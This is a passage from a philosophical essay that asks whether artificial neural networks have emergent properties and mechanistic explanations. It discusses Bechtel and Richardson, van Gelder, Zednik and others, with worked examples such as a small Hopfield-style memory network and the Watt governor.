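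Their example is a chain of three enzymes that convert one substance into another by way of two intermediates. Suppose the chain is in a steady state, and let *x* and *y* be small departures of the two intermediates from their steady levels. With numbers chosen to keep the sums easy, the equations might be

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - y$$

If an experimenter holds the second intermediate at its steady level, *y* is 0 and any disturbance in *x* fades. Likewise, any disturbance in *y* fades if the first is held steady. Each half of the system is therefore stable. But when both are free to change, a typical disturbance eventually grows at a rate of √2 − 1, or about 0.41, doubling about every 1.7 units of time. The whole is unstable because the product of the effects between the halves (2 × 1) is greater than the product of the effects within them (1 × 1). This pattern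 is roughly the opposite of Simon's near-decomposability. Two stable halves can make an unstable whole only if each affects the other.

The same equations describe two connectionist units that excite each other through weights of 2 and 1. Either unit's activity dies away when the other is held at zero. When neither is held at zero, the activity of both grows until their activation functions level off. So if the argument works for enzymes, it should work for any network in which activity circulates.

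However, anyone who knows that the weights are 2 and 1 can predict the growth before connecting the units. Something similar seems true of the enzymes. Boogerd and colleagues themselves describe how modellers measure each enzyme's response to the relevant substances in a test tube, then calculate how the whole chain will behave. This looks like the deduction that Broad's test requires to be impossible.

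A partial answer is that an enzyme's actual sensitivity depends on the concentrations around it, which depend on the state of the whole system. An experimenter who recreates those concentrations for a single enzyme is using information about the whole, so the result is a reconstruction and not a prediction. This is a fair point about an experiment at one chosen concentration, but it has less force when the experimenter has measured the enzyme's response across the whole range of concentrations and can calculate the actual ones from the equations. The example does show that two stable systems can combine into an unstable one, but it is less convincing as a case in which complete knowledge of the parts would not be enough.

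Artificial networks are an even less promising case. A unit responds to given inputs in the same way wherever it is, and Broad allows us to know the arrangement, which for a network includes the weights. A larger network might surprise a researcher who had only watched the units in smaller ones, but someone who knew the activation functions and weights would have no reason to be surprised.

### Is emergence only a fact about our evidence?

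The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected in 1961 that a property is emergent only relative to a theory. A property that chemists cannot deduce from current theory may follow from a better one, as happened with chemical bonds. Calling a property emergent would then describe our knowledge rather than the system.

Boogerd and colleagues reply that their definition assumes knowledge of all the causes and all the right theories, so ignorance cannot make a property emergent. Leaving out larger and equally complex systems does not assume ignorance either. We may know all about them, but we are not allowed to use that knowledge in the deduction because it would make the answer trivial.

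This reply answers the worry about ignorance, but not Nagel's other claim, that statements about emergence describe logical relations between other statements. Whether a property is horizontally emergent still depends on which facts we allow into the deduction, and so on which systems count as simpler. Boogerd and colleagues say that complexity depends on the structure and interactions of the parts, not their number, but they offer no way to measure it and use the number of parts as a stand-in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Emergent Properties*, Broad was already using a test about knowledge to define something he took to be a feature of the world.

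Butterfield accepts this kind of relativity in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, where he defines emergent behaviour as novel and robust relative to some comparison class, and reduction as a kind of deduction. On these definitions, a property can be both emergent and reducible. Producing past tenses, for instance, is certainly novel relative to single units, even if we can deduce every answer from the weights.

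### Needing new concepts

In *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, a blog post about his 2016 book on emergence, Humphreys describes a sense of the term that is explicitly about how people represent things. Conceptual emergence occurs when we have to introduce a different way of representing something in order to understand it or represent it effectively. For example, the rules of the Game of Life refer only to cells and their neighbours, but someone explaining why two distant patterns collided will want to talk about gliders and where they were heading. By contrast, we need no new concept for the heap's mass and hardly need one for the gears.

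Humphreys tests the idea on networks that recognise images. These networks seem good candidates because each layer represents the image in a new way that depends on the layer before it. At first, researchers did not understand why the networks worked so well, because nobody could read the representations in the inner layers. Humphreys compares those representations to raw data from a CT scanner, which look meaningless to most people until a mathematical transformation turns them into a picture.

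In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found a transformation of this kind for image networks. They used a second network to trace the activity in a given layer back to the pixels it depended on. As Humphreys describes the results, the first layer represents edges, the next represents combinations of edges, and later layers build on these until the network can classify the image. He concludes that this step-by-step construction undermines the original impression of emergence. Someone who sees only the pixels and the word "dog" may think that something new has appeared from nowhere, because they haven't seen how the layers build each representation from simpler ones.

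The argument is persuasive about the impression, but it does not show that image networks fail to meet Humphreys' own definition of conceptual emergence. The explanation uses the concept of an edge, which is not one of the concepts used to describe single pixels. If people need that concept to understand the network, conceptual emergence has occurred, although the way the layers build on one another takes away its mystery.

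Humphreys also leaves open whether the readable pictures are partly a product of the transformation. In the comments on his post, he adds that covering part of an object can make an image network fail suddenly, while people cope well with partly hidden objects. This suggests to him that the network may not combine parts into wholes as reliably as language does. He also wonders about networks that learn without human labels, whose representations might be stable yet match no concept people already have. Such a network would be a better test of conceptual emergence than one trained to use human categories.

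### The verdict for each sense

| Sense of "emergent" | Mass of a heap | Two gears | Pattern in the Game of Life | Trained network with known weights | Conflict with mechanistic explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the whole has the property (Stephan's three theses) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The property is not an aggregate (Wimsatt) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only a step-by-step simulation can derive it (Bedau's weak emergence) | No | No | Some patterns, but not a lone glider | Probably some of its behaviour | No |
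| The parts' behaviour does not follow from simpler wholes (horizontal emergence) | No | No | No | No, if we may use the activation functions and weights | No |
| The property does not follow even from what the parts do in the whole (vertical emergence) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| People need new concepts to understand it (Humphreys) | No | Hardly | Yes | Usually | No |

Only vertical emergence would conflict with mechanistic explanation, and an artificial network does not have it. Critics who doubt that networks have mechanistic explanations therefore need an argument that does not rely on emergence. But their opponents cannot establish that networks have such explanations just by showing that emergence and mechanism are compatible. Wimsatt's oscillator and the pair of gears demonstrate this compatibility, but their parts have separate functions, unlike the units of many networks.

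## Bechtel and Richardson's argument that network behaviour follows from the connections

Engineers can explain Wimsatt's oscillator because each of its parts does something different. Bechtel and Richardson defended the bolder claim that a network can have a mechanistic explanation even if none of its units has its own function. They argued this in chapter 9 of *Discovering Complexity*, "'Emergent' Phenomena in Interconnected Networks", a year after their paper "Emergent Phenomena and Complex Systems".

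### The argument and its cases

Reconstructed step by step, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The behaviour belongs to the whole network, and no unit has it alone.
2. No unit performs a recognisable part of the task.
3. The units' simple rules and the pattern of connections between them fix the behaviour.
4. The behaviour is therefore systemic without being mysterious.

The first premise is easy to satisfy, since even a pair of gears does so. The second distinguishes many networks from gears and oscillators. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen's textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* states bluntly: the units are identical and "stupid", and intelligent performance comes from the pattern of connection strengths.

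The chapter opens with a section called "Dispensing with Modules" and then discusses three cases. The first comes from John Hughlings Jackson, a nineteenth-century English neurologist who described the nervous system as a hierarchy. Its higher levels represent the same bodily movements as the lower ones, but in more complex combinations, so no movement has a single centre to itself. Jackson also warned that finding the damage that destroys speech is not the same as finding where speech is located.

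The second and longest case is parallel distributed processing, Rumelhart and McClelland's name for their kind of connectionism. The third is gene regulation, in which genes switch one another on and off. Stuart Kauffman, who did the best-known work on such gene networks, simulated genes with random connections in 1969. He found that if each gene had only two inputs, the network soon settled into one of a few repeating cycles. He compared these cycles to the different types of cell in a body, although no gene in the simulation had the function of producing a cell type. In *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order*, he describes an ordered and a chaotic regime for such networks, with a narrow complex regime on the boundary between them.

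Bechtel and Richardson devote an earlier chapter, "The Rejection of Mechanism", to scientists who drew the opposite conclusion from systems that act as a whole. In the 1820s the physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away animals' brains slice by slice and found that the animals' abilities faded together, which persuaded him that the cerebral hemispheres work as a single unit. Vitalists went further and denied that any mechanism could account for living things. Bechtel and Abrahamsen think the vitalists had a point against the mechanisms of Descartes, who appealed only to the shape and motion of parts. From the 1860s, beginning with Claude Bernard, biologists responded by paying as much attention to how parts are organised as to the parts themselves. Bechtel and Richardson take this further with networks, whose behaviour they explain almost entirely by organisation.

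Chapter 2 of the book gives some reason to count such an explanation as mechanistic, since it describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies a machine's parts and organisation and shows how its behaviour results from them. But it also describes each part of a machine as performing its own function. *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* argues that philosophers who drop that requirement risk making "mechanistic" too broad to mean much.

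### Where the argument leaves human understanding

The four steps don't imply that people can follow how the network works, and Bechtel and Richardson were pessimistic that they could. In the book's opening chapters, they observe that people like to trace a machine's operation one step at a time. This works if a few parts act in turn. If later stages feed back to earlier ones, they think that following every component through the whole machine "is liable to be futile". They then call complex systems psychologically and computationally unmanageable for humans.

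Bechtel and Richardson borrow an illustration from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Suppose someone wants to predict a population's genetic make-up for ten genes, each with two versions. If the genes are inherited independently, ten numbers are enough, one for the frequency of each gene's first version. If the genes are linked, the prediction has to track the frequency of every combination of versions. There are 1,024 combinations, so this takes 1,023 numbers, since the last frequency follows from the rest.

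Bechtel and Richardson also cite research on chess by William Chase and Herbert Simon. Expert players can reconstruct a position from a real game after seeing it for a few seconds, while novices can place only a few pieces. The experts lose this advantage when the position makes no strategic sense. Chase and Simon proposed that experts remember familiar groups of pieces as single items. Bechtel and Richardson conclude that people may need to represent a subject as a hierarchy of separable parts to understand it at all.

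Bechtel and Richardson introduce decomposition as the strategy that makes a system intelligible, but it seems to fail for the network. They had said from the start that it does not suit every case, and they return to it in the book's last chapter to put it "in perspective". But if decomposition fails, a mechanism could be complete, contain nothing mysterious and still be impossible for anyone to understand.

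### A memory network with eight units

A network small enough to check by hand makes the premises easier to judge. The one below is a relative of Hopfield's memory network. It has eight units, each of which is normally at +1 or −1, and it stores three patterns:

- A: `++++----`
- B: `++--++--`
- C: `+-+-+-+-`

Each weight is the sum, over the three patterns, of the product of the two units' values:

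$$w_{ij} = A_iA_j + B_iB_j + C_iC_j$$

Units 1 and 2 have the same value in A and B but different values in C, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Units 1 and 8 differ in all three patterns, so their weight is −3. Every unit also has a connection to itself, with a weight of 3. The full set is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1&-1&1&-1&-1&-3\\1&3&-1&1&-1&1&-3&-1\\1&-1&3&1&-1&-3&1&-1\\-1&1&1&3&-3&-1&-1&1\\1&-1&-1&-3&3&1&1&-1\\-1&1&-3&-1&1&3&-1&1\\-1&-3&1&-1&1&-1&3&1\\-3&-1&-1&1&-1&1&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

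All the units update at once. Each adds up its weighted inputs, becomes +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and stays as it is if the total is zero. (Hopfield's own network updates one unit at a time and has no self-connections.)

If the network is in pattern A, every unit at +1 receives an input of 8, and every unit at −1 receives −8. Each input supports its unit's current state, so A stays as it is. The same is true of B and C.

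Now suppose unit 1 is wrong, so that the network starts from `-+++----` instead of A. The inputs to the eight units are

2, 6, 6, 10, −10, −6, −6, −2.

The inputs have the same signs as pattern A, so a single update repairs the error. The same is true for any single wrong unit in any of the three patterns. Reversing one unit changes the input to another by twice the weight between them, which is at most 6. The supporting input was 8, so at least 2 remains in all 24 cases.

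The network can also complete a pattern from a fragment. If we set the first three units to `+++` and the other five to 0, the inputs are 5, 3, 3, 1, −1, −3, −3 and −5, and the next state is A. Starting with `++-` retrieves B, and `+-+` retrieves C. This is content-addressable memory, in which part of a memory is enough to retrieve the rest, whereas a computer normally retrieves a file by its location. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2002), in the second edition of *Connectionism and the Mind*, count this among the attractions of connectionism. Their introductory example is a simulation about members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, which can retrieve a person's properties from a name or a name from the properties.

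Another attraction on their list is graceful degradation, meaning that damage makes a network gradually worse instead of stopping it. Silencing any one unit lowers the supporting input to the others from 8 to 5 at worst. For example, if we silence unit 1 while the network is in pattern A, the supporting inputs to units 2 to 8 become 7, 7, 9, 9, 7, 7 and 5. Two of them rise because unit 1 had been reducing the supporting input to those units.

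The damage does show when the network also has an error to repair. With all eight units working, one update repairs an error in any single unit. With one unit silenced, it repairs six of the seven possible single-unit errors among the rest. With two silenced, it repairs about 43% of the six possible errors on average, and between none and four of them depending on which two units are missing. A researcher who silenced the units one at a time to find where memory A is stored would find no unit whose loss removed A but left B and C intact.

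The network also has a stable pattern that nobody stored, `+++-+---`, in which each unit has the value it has in at least two of A, B and C. This pattern gives the units inputs of 12, 4, 4, −4, 4, −4, −4 and −12, which have the same signs as the pattern, so the network stays in it indefinitely. Of the network's 256 possible states, 14 are stable in this way: the three stored patterns, their mirror images (with every plus and minus exchanged) and eight blends like this one.

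We can't find a memory in a single connection either. Storing A changed all 64 weights by 1, up or down. Each connection with a weight of 1 or −1 supports two of the memories and works against the third, and each with a weight of 3 or −3 supports all three equally.

The first three steps of the argument therefore seem to be true of this network. It stores and repairs patterns, which no unit does alone. No unit is dedicated to a particular memory. The weights and the update rule are enough to derive everything the network does, including its mistakes.

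### Dividing the network by patterns

There is nevertheless a way to take this network apart. Treat A, B and C as lists of eight numbers, and multiply each by the table of weights:

$$WA = 8A, \qquad WB = 8B, \qquad WC = 8C$$

Each result contains only the pattern that went in. Any two patterns agree on four units and disagree on four, so the contributions from the other two memories cancel out. A, B and C are directions at right angles to one another in an eight-dimensional space of activity. They define a subspace whose directions need not line up with individual units.

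We can then describe any state of the network by its overlap with each pattern, which is the number of units that match minus the number that do not. If the overlaps with A, B and C are *a*, *b* and *c*, the inputs to the eight units are

$$aA + bB + cC$$

The damaged version of A, `-+++----`, has overlaps of 6, −2 and −2. Unit 1 is +1 in all three patterns, so its input is 6 − 2 − 2 = 2, as before. These three overlaps are enough to work out the inputs to all eight units, so any two states with the same overlaps produce the same inputs.

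In this description the parts have separate jobs. The part of the weights that belongs to A measures the overlap between the current state and A, then pushes every unit towards A, or away from it if the overlap is negative. We can also remove this part on its own, which no experiment that silences single units can do. Subtracting the product *A<sub>i</sub>A<sub>j</sub>* from every weight deletes memory A, but multiplying B or C by the new weights still gives exactly 8 times the pattern.

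The weights also multiply any mixture of the patterns, such as A + B, by 8, so we cannot identify A, B and C as the right directions from the weights alone. We also need the units' rule, which limits the network to states made up only of +1s and −1s. Of those states, only the three patterns and their mirror images are multiplied by exactly 8. The jobs are also separate only until each unit takes the sign of its total, when the effect of one memory depends on how strong the others are at that moment. With overlaps of 6, −2 and −2, the network goes to A, but with overlaps of 4, 4 and 4, it stays in the blend.

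Anyone who looked for groups of units would have missed this division. The strongest connections between different units, at −3, join units 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Grouping the units by the strength of their interactions, as Yang suggests, would give these four pairs, none of which corresponds to a memory. Bechtel later associated mechanisms with modules whose members are densely connected to one another. Looking for such modules would not reveal the division either, because every unit is connected to every other.

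*Getting over Atomism* criticises what it calls "holist inferences", which conclude that functional decomposition must fail because parts interact or depend on the network around them. The eight-unit network is a good counterexample. Its units do depend on the network around them, but it does not follow that the network has no functional decomposition. The title of the chapter's closing section rejects both functional decomposition and localization, but for this network it is clear only that functions are not localized in single units.

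This doesn't undermine their conclusion and, if anything, makes the behaviour less mysterious. But the example is unusually favourable, because its patterns are exactly at right angles to each other and we knew them in advance. Nobody has a list of the relevant directions for a network trained by backpropagation.

### Does fixing the behaviour explain it?

According to the third premise, the rules and connections fix what the network does. But a system's complete rules can fix its behaviour without making clear why it behaves that way. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen (2013), in *Evolution and Modularity*, give an example adapted from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. It raises the same problem in a simpler form, though it isn't a connectionist network.

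Robby is a simulated robot that collects soda cans on a 10-by-10 grid. It can detect only the contents of its own square and the four next to it. Its program is a list of 243 digits, each of which specifies the move to make in one of the situations it can encounter. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen started with random lists and simulated evolution, combining and mutating the lists that collected the most cans to form the next generation. After about 800 generations, the best lists began to outperform a human-designed one, and they eventually scored 480 points to its 440.

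Anyone can read the winning list and look up what Robby will do in any situation. Yet one of the best versions sometimes moves away from a can without picking it up, which looks like a mistake. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen found the reason only by watching the robot's behaviour as a whole. Robby has no memory, and the can it leaves behind marks the place while it checks the neighbouring squares for more. This works only in combination with the robot's other movements, so changing one digit in the list alters how useful many of the others are.

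Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen complain that Bechtel and Richardson never offered a theory of what makes taking a system apart explanatory. For Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen, an explanation must support correct inferences about what would happen if things were different, so someone must be able to track how the effects of a local change spread through the system. Humphreys makes a related point in *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*. He contrasts a detailed study of how one layer leads to the next with abstract statements that one thing depends on another, which he thinks leave the connections "mysterious and unexplained".

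The best reply is that a pattern of connections is more than a list of weights, and that we can answer these questions if we know the pattern. For example, if we removed the self-connections from the eight-unit network and started again from A with unit 1 wrong, unit 1 would recover, but unit 8 would receive an input of +1 and go wrong. At the next update unit 8 would recover and unit 1 would go wrong, and the error would alternate between them forever.

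Or suppose we store a fourth pattern, `+--+-++-`, which agrees with each of the others on exactly four units. Most of the weights become zero, leaving each unit with a connection of 4 to itself and one of −4 to the unit it always differs from. The network then stays in whatever state we put it in, so it can no longer correct errors. It also becomes perfectly decomposable into four separate pairs of units, so in this case the change that makes the network easier to decompose also makes it less useful as a memory.

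The reply works for this network because we can explain briefly why it repairs errors. The stored pattern contributes 8, and a single error takes away at most 6. This explanation covers all 24 cases and also lets us predict when repair will fail. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen could find no such explanation for Robby's list. A computer could still change one digit, run the robot again and report the new score, but we would learn the effect of only that change, which would help little in predicting the effect of the next.

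So the third premise rules out an extra ingredient and shows that the behaviour can be derived. To give an explanation of the kind Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen want, the argument also needs the premise that somebody can describe the connections in a way that shows how the behaviour depends on them. The eight-unit network satisfies that premise, but each larger network has to be checked separately.

### Where the weights came from

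Another objector accepts that the weights explain the behaviour but says that they need explaining too, because each one results from many small corrections during training. On this view, the past-tense network's 760 weights explain why it gives a certain ending, but not why the weights have those values. The real explanation would be the training, meaning the examples, the learning rule and the starting weights.

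The natural reply is that how a thing works and how it came to be are different questions. A physiologist can explain how the heart pumps without saying how hearts evolved. Similarly, two networks with the same weights and rules will respond to an input the same way, even if one was trained and an engineer set the other's weights by hand.

The eight-unit network supports this. We can store A, B and C in any order and get the same weights. We can also replace any of them with its mirror image, because reversing the signs of both units leaves their product unchanged. Eight different sets of three patterns therefore give the same 64 weights. We can't work out from the weights which set was stored, but we don't need to know that to predict what the network will do.

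Knowing the history also helps less than the objection assumes. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen could have kept a record of every generation of Robby's ancestors, and it would have shown that leaving the can behind survived because it raised the score, but not how it did so. They therefore argue that peculiar histories are not the only reason evolved designs are hard to understand.

The weights are enough to explain why the network settles into certain states, but not why it remembers correctly. The mirror image of A, `----++++`, is exactly as stable as A, and nothing about the weights makes one a memory and the other a mistake. We call the mirror image a false memory because nobody stored it, which is a fact about the network's past. To explain why the network remembers correctly, we also have to say what it was supposed to remember.

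Bechtel and Richardson themselves give some support to the objection. They compare developing theories to growing organisms, whose structures, they say, nobody can understand apart from the earlier stages that produced them. They would presumably say something similar about a network that learns. The comparison fits best where the phenomenon is itself a change over time, such as the shift from "went" to "goed" in the first past-tense model. No single set of weights can explain that shift, which is why Pinker and Prince's complaint about the training examples mattered.

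## Whether an explanation without specialised parts is still mechanistic

Bechtel and Richardson gave up functional decomposition and localization for networks but kept the word "mechanistic". If a mechanistic explanation has to assign separate tasks to parts, many networks don't have one, but if it only has to describe parts and their organisation, critics say, almost everything has one. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, mentions fluids as a borderline case. A fluid's flow results from the interactions of its molecules, but swapping the molecules around doesn't change the overall flow, so if fluids count as mechanisms, it is hard to think of anything that doesn't.

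Van Gelder avoided the dilemma by arguing that networks call for a different kind of explanation altogether.

### Eggshells and engines

In 1981 the philosopher John Haugeland distinguished three kinds of scientific explanation. A deductive-nomological explanation shows that something follows from a general law. A morphological explanation appeals to a structure and to the abilities of whatever has that structure. An eggshell, for example, resists breaking when we press on its ends because its shape spreads the pressure. A systematic explanation also appeals to a structure, but one whose distinct parts interact in an organised way. To explain a car engine, we describe what the carburettor, cylinders and radiator each do and how they work together to turn the driveshaft.

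Explaining a network by its pattern of connections, as Bechtel and Richardson do, is rather like explaining an eggshell by its shape. In both cases the material is much the same throughout, and the explanation depends mostly on how it is arranged. Van Gelder thought morphological explanation, which appeals to shape or structure, unsuitable for networks because it doesn't describe quantities that change and depend on one another. His objection is a good one for Hopfield's memory network, which takes many steps to settle, but weaker for the past-tense network, whose activity passes from input to output only once.

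He rejected deductive-nomological explanation because the equations that govern a particular network are not general laws and are usually too unwieldy to be illuminating. He argued that systematic explanation is of little help because a network's parts are "so many and so similar". Some of the most useful quantities also don't belong to any part. One is the energy of a Hopfield network, which is calculated from the state of the whole network and falls as the network settles.

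Van Gelder's points make a systematic, part-by-part explanation of a network look difficult, but they don't rule one out. The heart has billions of cells, but physiologists can group them into four chambers. Similar parts can have different jobs, like the "or" and "and" units in the network that computes "one or the other but not both". Like a network's energy, an engine's temperature belongs to no single part, and we can still explain the engine part by part.

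### Explaining by paths

Van Gelder's alternative, which he called dynamical explanation, explains a network's behaviour by the path of its activity through a space of possible states. In the simpler case of a pendulum, the state is just two numbers, the position and velocity of the bob, so the swing is a path through a two-dimensional space. Someone who knows all the paths can predict how the pendulum will move from any starting position and velocity.

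The same kind of knowledge helps with networks. A Hopfield network settles in one state and not another because it started in that state's basin of attraction, the set of starting points whose paths end there. On its own, this explanation nearly repeats what it is meant to explain. It becomes informative when we know enough about the basins to say where the network would have settled from other starting points.

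Van Gelder found the same style of explanation in Rumelhart and McClelland's account of why their past-tense model handled the unfamiliar verb "bid" correctly. The input pattern for "bid" is close to the patterns for other irregular verbs, and the trained network treats similar patterns in similar ways. The "path" here has only one step, from a point in input space to a point in output space.

His most striking example is a simple recurrent network that Jeff Elman trained to predict the next word of a sentence. At each step, the hidden units receive one new word and a copy of their own previous activity, so their state also depends on the earlier words. If a sentence begins "boys who chase the dog", the next verb has to agree with "boys", so the network must somehow preserve the plural while it processes four more words.

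There are too many hidden units to plot the path directly, so Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activity varies most. He then plotted the path in two selected dimensions. On van Gelder's account, the network predicts the right word because its path has encoded the structure of the sentence so far. Van Gelder thought a series of such plots gave at least a little understanding.

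Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, interprets Elman's analysis as a mechanistic explanation that reveals three component operations: identifying whether a noun is singular or plural, whether it is a subject or an object, and whether a verb requires, allows or rules out a direct object. All three are spread across the hidden layer, so none can be assigned to a single unit. As with the memories in the eight-unit network, any part with a separate job would have to be a direction in the space of activity.

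Principal component analysis can show that the hidden units' activity differs after "boy" and "boys", but not that the network uses this difference when it predicts the verb, so it cannot establish as much as Zednik wants. An experimenter could test whether the network uses the difference by shifting the activity along the singular–plural direction in the middle of a sentence. If the network then predicted a singular verb where it had predicted a plural one, and its other predictions stayed the same, that would be good evidence for a separate operation. Van Gelder's explanation is compatible with any result, since the altered activity would simply follow a different path. His explanation is therefore harder to refute than Zednik's, but less informative about how the network works.

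### The Watt governor

In a later paper, from 1995, van Gelder used James Watt's centrifugal governor as a model of a system that isn't divided into parts each responsible for one step of a task. The governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms, which swing outwards and upwards as the spindle speeds up. A linkage closes the steam valve as the arms rise. Van Gelder contrasted this device with an imaginary computer-controlled governor that measures the speed, compares it with the desired speed and calculates how far to move the valve.

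Bechtel replied that the Watt governor has parts with distinct jobs too. The valve controls the steam, and the flywheel turns at a speed that depends on the steam. The arms convert that speed into an angle, which is something a linkage can use. In a simplified governor, arms of length *l* turning at ω radians per second settle at an angle θ from the vertical given by

$$\cos\theta = \frac{g}{l\omega^2}$$

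where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the arms are 30 centimetres long, the angle is about 23 degrees at 57 revolutions a minute and about 59 degrees at 76.

Bechtel accepted that these jobs differ from the steps of the computer-controlled governor, since no part of Watt's device compares two speeds or calculates anything. An engineer who listed the necessary tasks in advance, then looked for a part to perform each one, would wrongly conclude that the governor had no specialised parts. Bechtel thought people could make the same mistake about the brain, whose component tasks need not match those that a linguist or psychologist would name.

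The warning also applies to trained networks. The past-tense network has no part for adding "-ed" and no part for looking up exceptions, but it might divide the work in a way grammarians have never thought of. But the governor is an easy case. It has few parts, its arms and valve look different, and an engineer can remove them one at a time. Van Gelder said that a network's parts are numerous and alike.

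### Integrated systems and uniform networks

Bechtel also criticised the psychologist Guy Van Orden and his colleagues, who doubted that researchers could divide the mind into components, partly because the brain is so densely interconnected. Bechtel objected that they considered only two extremes, fully isolated components and a system in which everything depends on everything else, and overlooked the integrated systems in between.

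His main example is a 1991 map of the macaque monkey's visual system by Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen. It shows 32 brain areas with roughly 300 connections between them, most of which run in both directions. That is nearly a third of the 992 connections there would be if every area sent one to every other. Yet recordings from single cells suggest that some areas deal with colour, others with shape and others with movement.

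Bechtel also thought that paths through a state space could describe activity inside such a system. Terrence Deacon suggested that language areas with similar functions form groups, each connected internally in both directions. As each group settles into a stable state, it passes information to areas closer to those that control speech movements. Areas that are close together can settle faster than distant ones, so timing differences may affect how the whole system works. In this account, researchers need dynamics to explain how each group settles, but the groups still have different functions.

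The visual system shows that densely connected parts can still be specialised. But we can't infer from this what to expect from a network whose units are all alike, because researchers could independently tell the visual areas apart before they asked how the areas interact.

The system that Jacobs, Jordan and Barto trained to locate and identify letters comes closer, since it consists entirely of ordinary connectionist units. A network without hidden units took over locating the letters, and one with hidden units took over identifying them. Bechtel stresses that this division of labour arose during learning, without anyone engineering it. He adds that modular systems of this kind avoid catastrophic interference, in which new learning wipes out what a network learned before.

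This shows that training can make groups of similar units specialise. However, the designers had already divided the units into groups, built another network to choose between the groups and given only some of them hidden units. Training determined only which group did which task. Bechtel's examples don't show whether training would create anything comparable to these groups in a single, fully connected layer.

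### Is localization a definition or a method?

In *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences*, Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argue that localization and decomposition define mechanistic explanation, and that some explanations in systems neuroscience, which studies how large networks in the brain work, violate both. They conclude that mechanists must either broaden their account or admit that it has counterexamples.

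Silberstein's 2021 sequel, *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences 2.0*, attributes the failure to the biological systems themselves, not to researchers' simplified models. A part can behave differently in different contexts, and features of the whole system can constrain what the parts do. In the passages Hochstein quotes, Silberstein points out that many different arrangements of cells and chemicals can have the same overall pattern of connections, so an explanation that depends on the pattern is partly independent of the wiring underneath. If mechanists count such explanations as mechanistic, he thinks, it is unclear how their view differs from the observation that things have causes and change over time.

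Hochstein replies that Silberstein has confused mechanisms with the methods people use to study them. Decomposition and localization are things researchers do, so a brain can neither have nor lack them. This is a fair point about wording, but Silberstein could easily say instead that the brain has too few parts with stable functions for researchers to find by these methods.

Hochstein's answer to the charge of triviality is better. He compares two explanations of why people fall asleep after taking opium. One states only that opium causes sleep, while the other describes how its chemicals act on structures and processes in the body. Both are causal, but only the second breaks the system into parts, and this remains true even if we call every system a mechanism. Hochstein adds that dynamical explanations are not empty even though virtually everything changes over time, because only some equations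 fit a given system.

However, on this answer, mechanistic explanations require decomposition and localization by definition, while almost anything can be a mechanism. A network without specialised parts would then be a mechanism that has no mechanistic explanation. This position is consistent, but it isn't what Bechtel and Richardson claim in their heading.

We could also defend their heading without making "mechanistic" apply to everything. We could require distinct, interacting parts whose arrangement affects the result, without requiring the parts to have separate jobs. An explanation of a sand heap's mass fails this test because the arrangement of the grains makes no difference. An explanation of only a fluid's overall flow fails for a similar reason. Haugeland's explanation of an eggshell's strength fails because it includes no distinct, interacting parts. An explanation of the past-tense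 network passes because the network's units interact and swapping two unequal weights usually changes some of its answers. So dropping localization doesn't make the account trivial, though it does allow a "mechanistic explanation" from which we learn little about what any part is for.

*Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* proposes a different revision to the account, replacing the idea of a component with the more general idea of an "enabling constraint". It argues that the function of starburst amacrine cells, which detect motion in the retina, doesn't arise from their structure in the way that the usual account of components requires.

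### Mechanisms described by equations

Zednik agrees with van Gelder that some dynamical explanations don't describe mechanisms. His example is the psychologist Scott Kelso's work on finger movements. People can wag both index fingers at the same rhythm in two stable ways. The fingers either move inwards and then outwards together, or move in parallel like windscreen wipers. If people speed up enough in the parallel pattern, they switch to the other without meaning to.

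If φ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

and the ratio *b/a* falls as the fingers move faster. In the parallel pattern, φ is 180 degrees. For a small deviation *x* from it, the equation reduces to *dx/dt* = (*a* − 4*b*)*x*. The deviation fades if *b/a* is above 0.25 and grows if it is below, so at high speeds the parallel pattern becomes unstable. In the other pattern φ is 0, and the corresponding equation is *dx/dt* = −(*a* + 4*b*)*x*, so small deviations always fade.

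This is an impressive prediction from a single equation, but the equation has no terms for muscles or nerves. As Zednik points out, we cannot tell from it which systems will behave this way. For that, we would have to know something about the mechanism that moves the fingers.

He contrasts this with Randall Beer's simulated agent, whose brain is a recurrent network of 14 neurons. Objects fall towards the agent, and it moves sideways to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Beer set the network's weights by simulated evolution. Unexpectedly, the successful agents moved back and forth under an object, as if scanning it, before they caught or avoided it.

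Sixteen equations completely describe the agent, the object and their interactions, but Zednik later remarked in *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* that they leave it unclear how the scanning arises. Beer explained more by treating the system as two components, the agent (its brain and body) and its surroundings. For each position of the object, he worked out the speed at which the agent would eventually move if its sensory input stayed fixed. This gave him a map of regions that push the agent towards the object or away from it. The agent reverses if it spends long enough in a region that pushes against its current motion, and overshoots if it passes through too quickly. The map also predicts the effects of altering the system. For instance, enlarging the central region makes the agent catch objects more often.

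Beer then explained the map itself by calculating a separate map for each of four neurons between the senses and the motors. The sum of these four maps was close to the map for the whole brain. A fifth neuron played no significant part.

The agent and its surroundings continually affect each other, and so do the neurons in its brain. Zednik therefore counts the system as non-decomposable in Simon's sense, yet Beer explained it in terms of its components. Zednik concludes that Simon's scale alone doesn't determine the limits of mechanistic explanation, because those limits also depend on researchers' methods. He says it is unclear how well Beer's methods would work on much larger systems.

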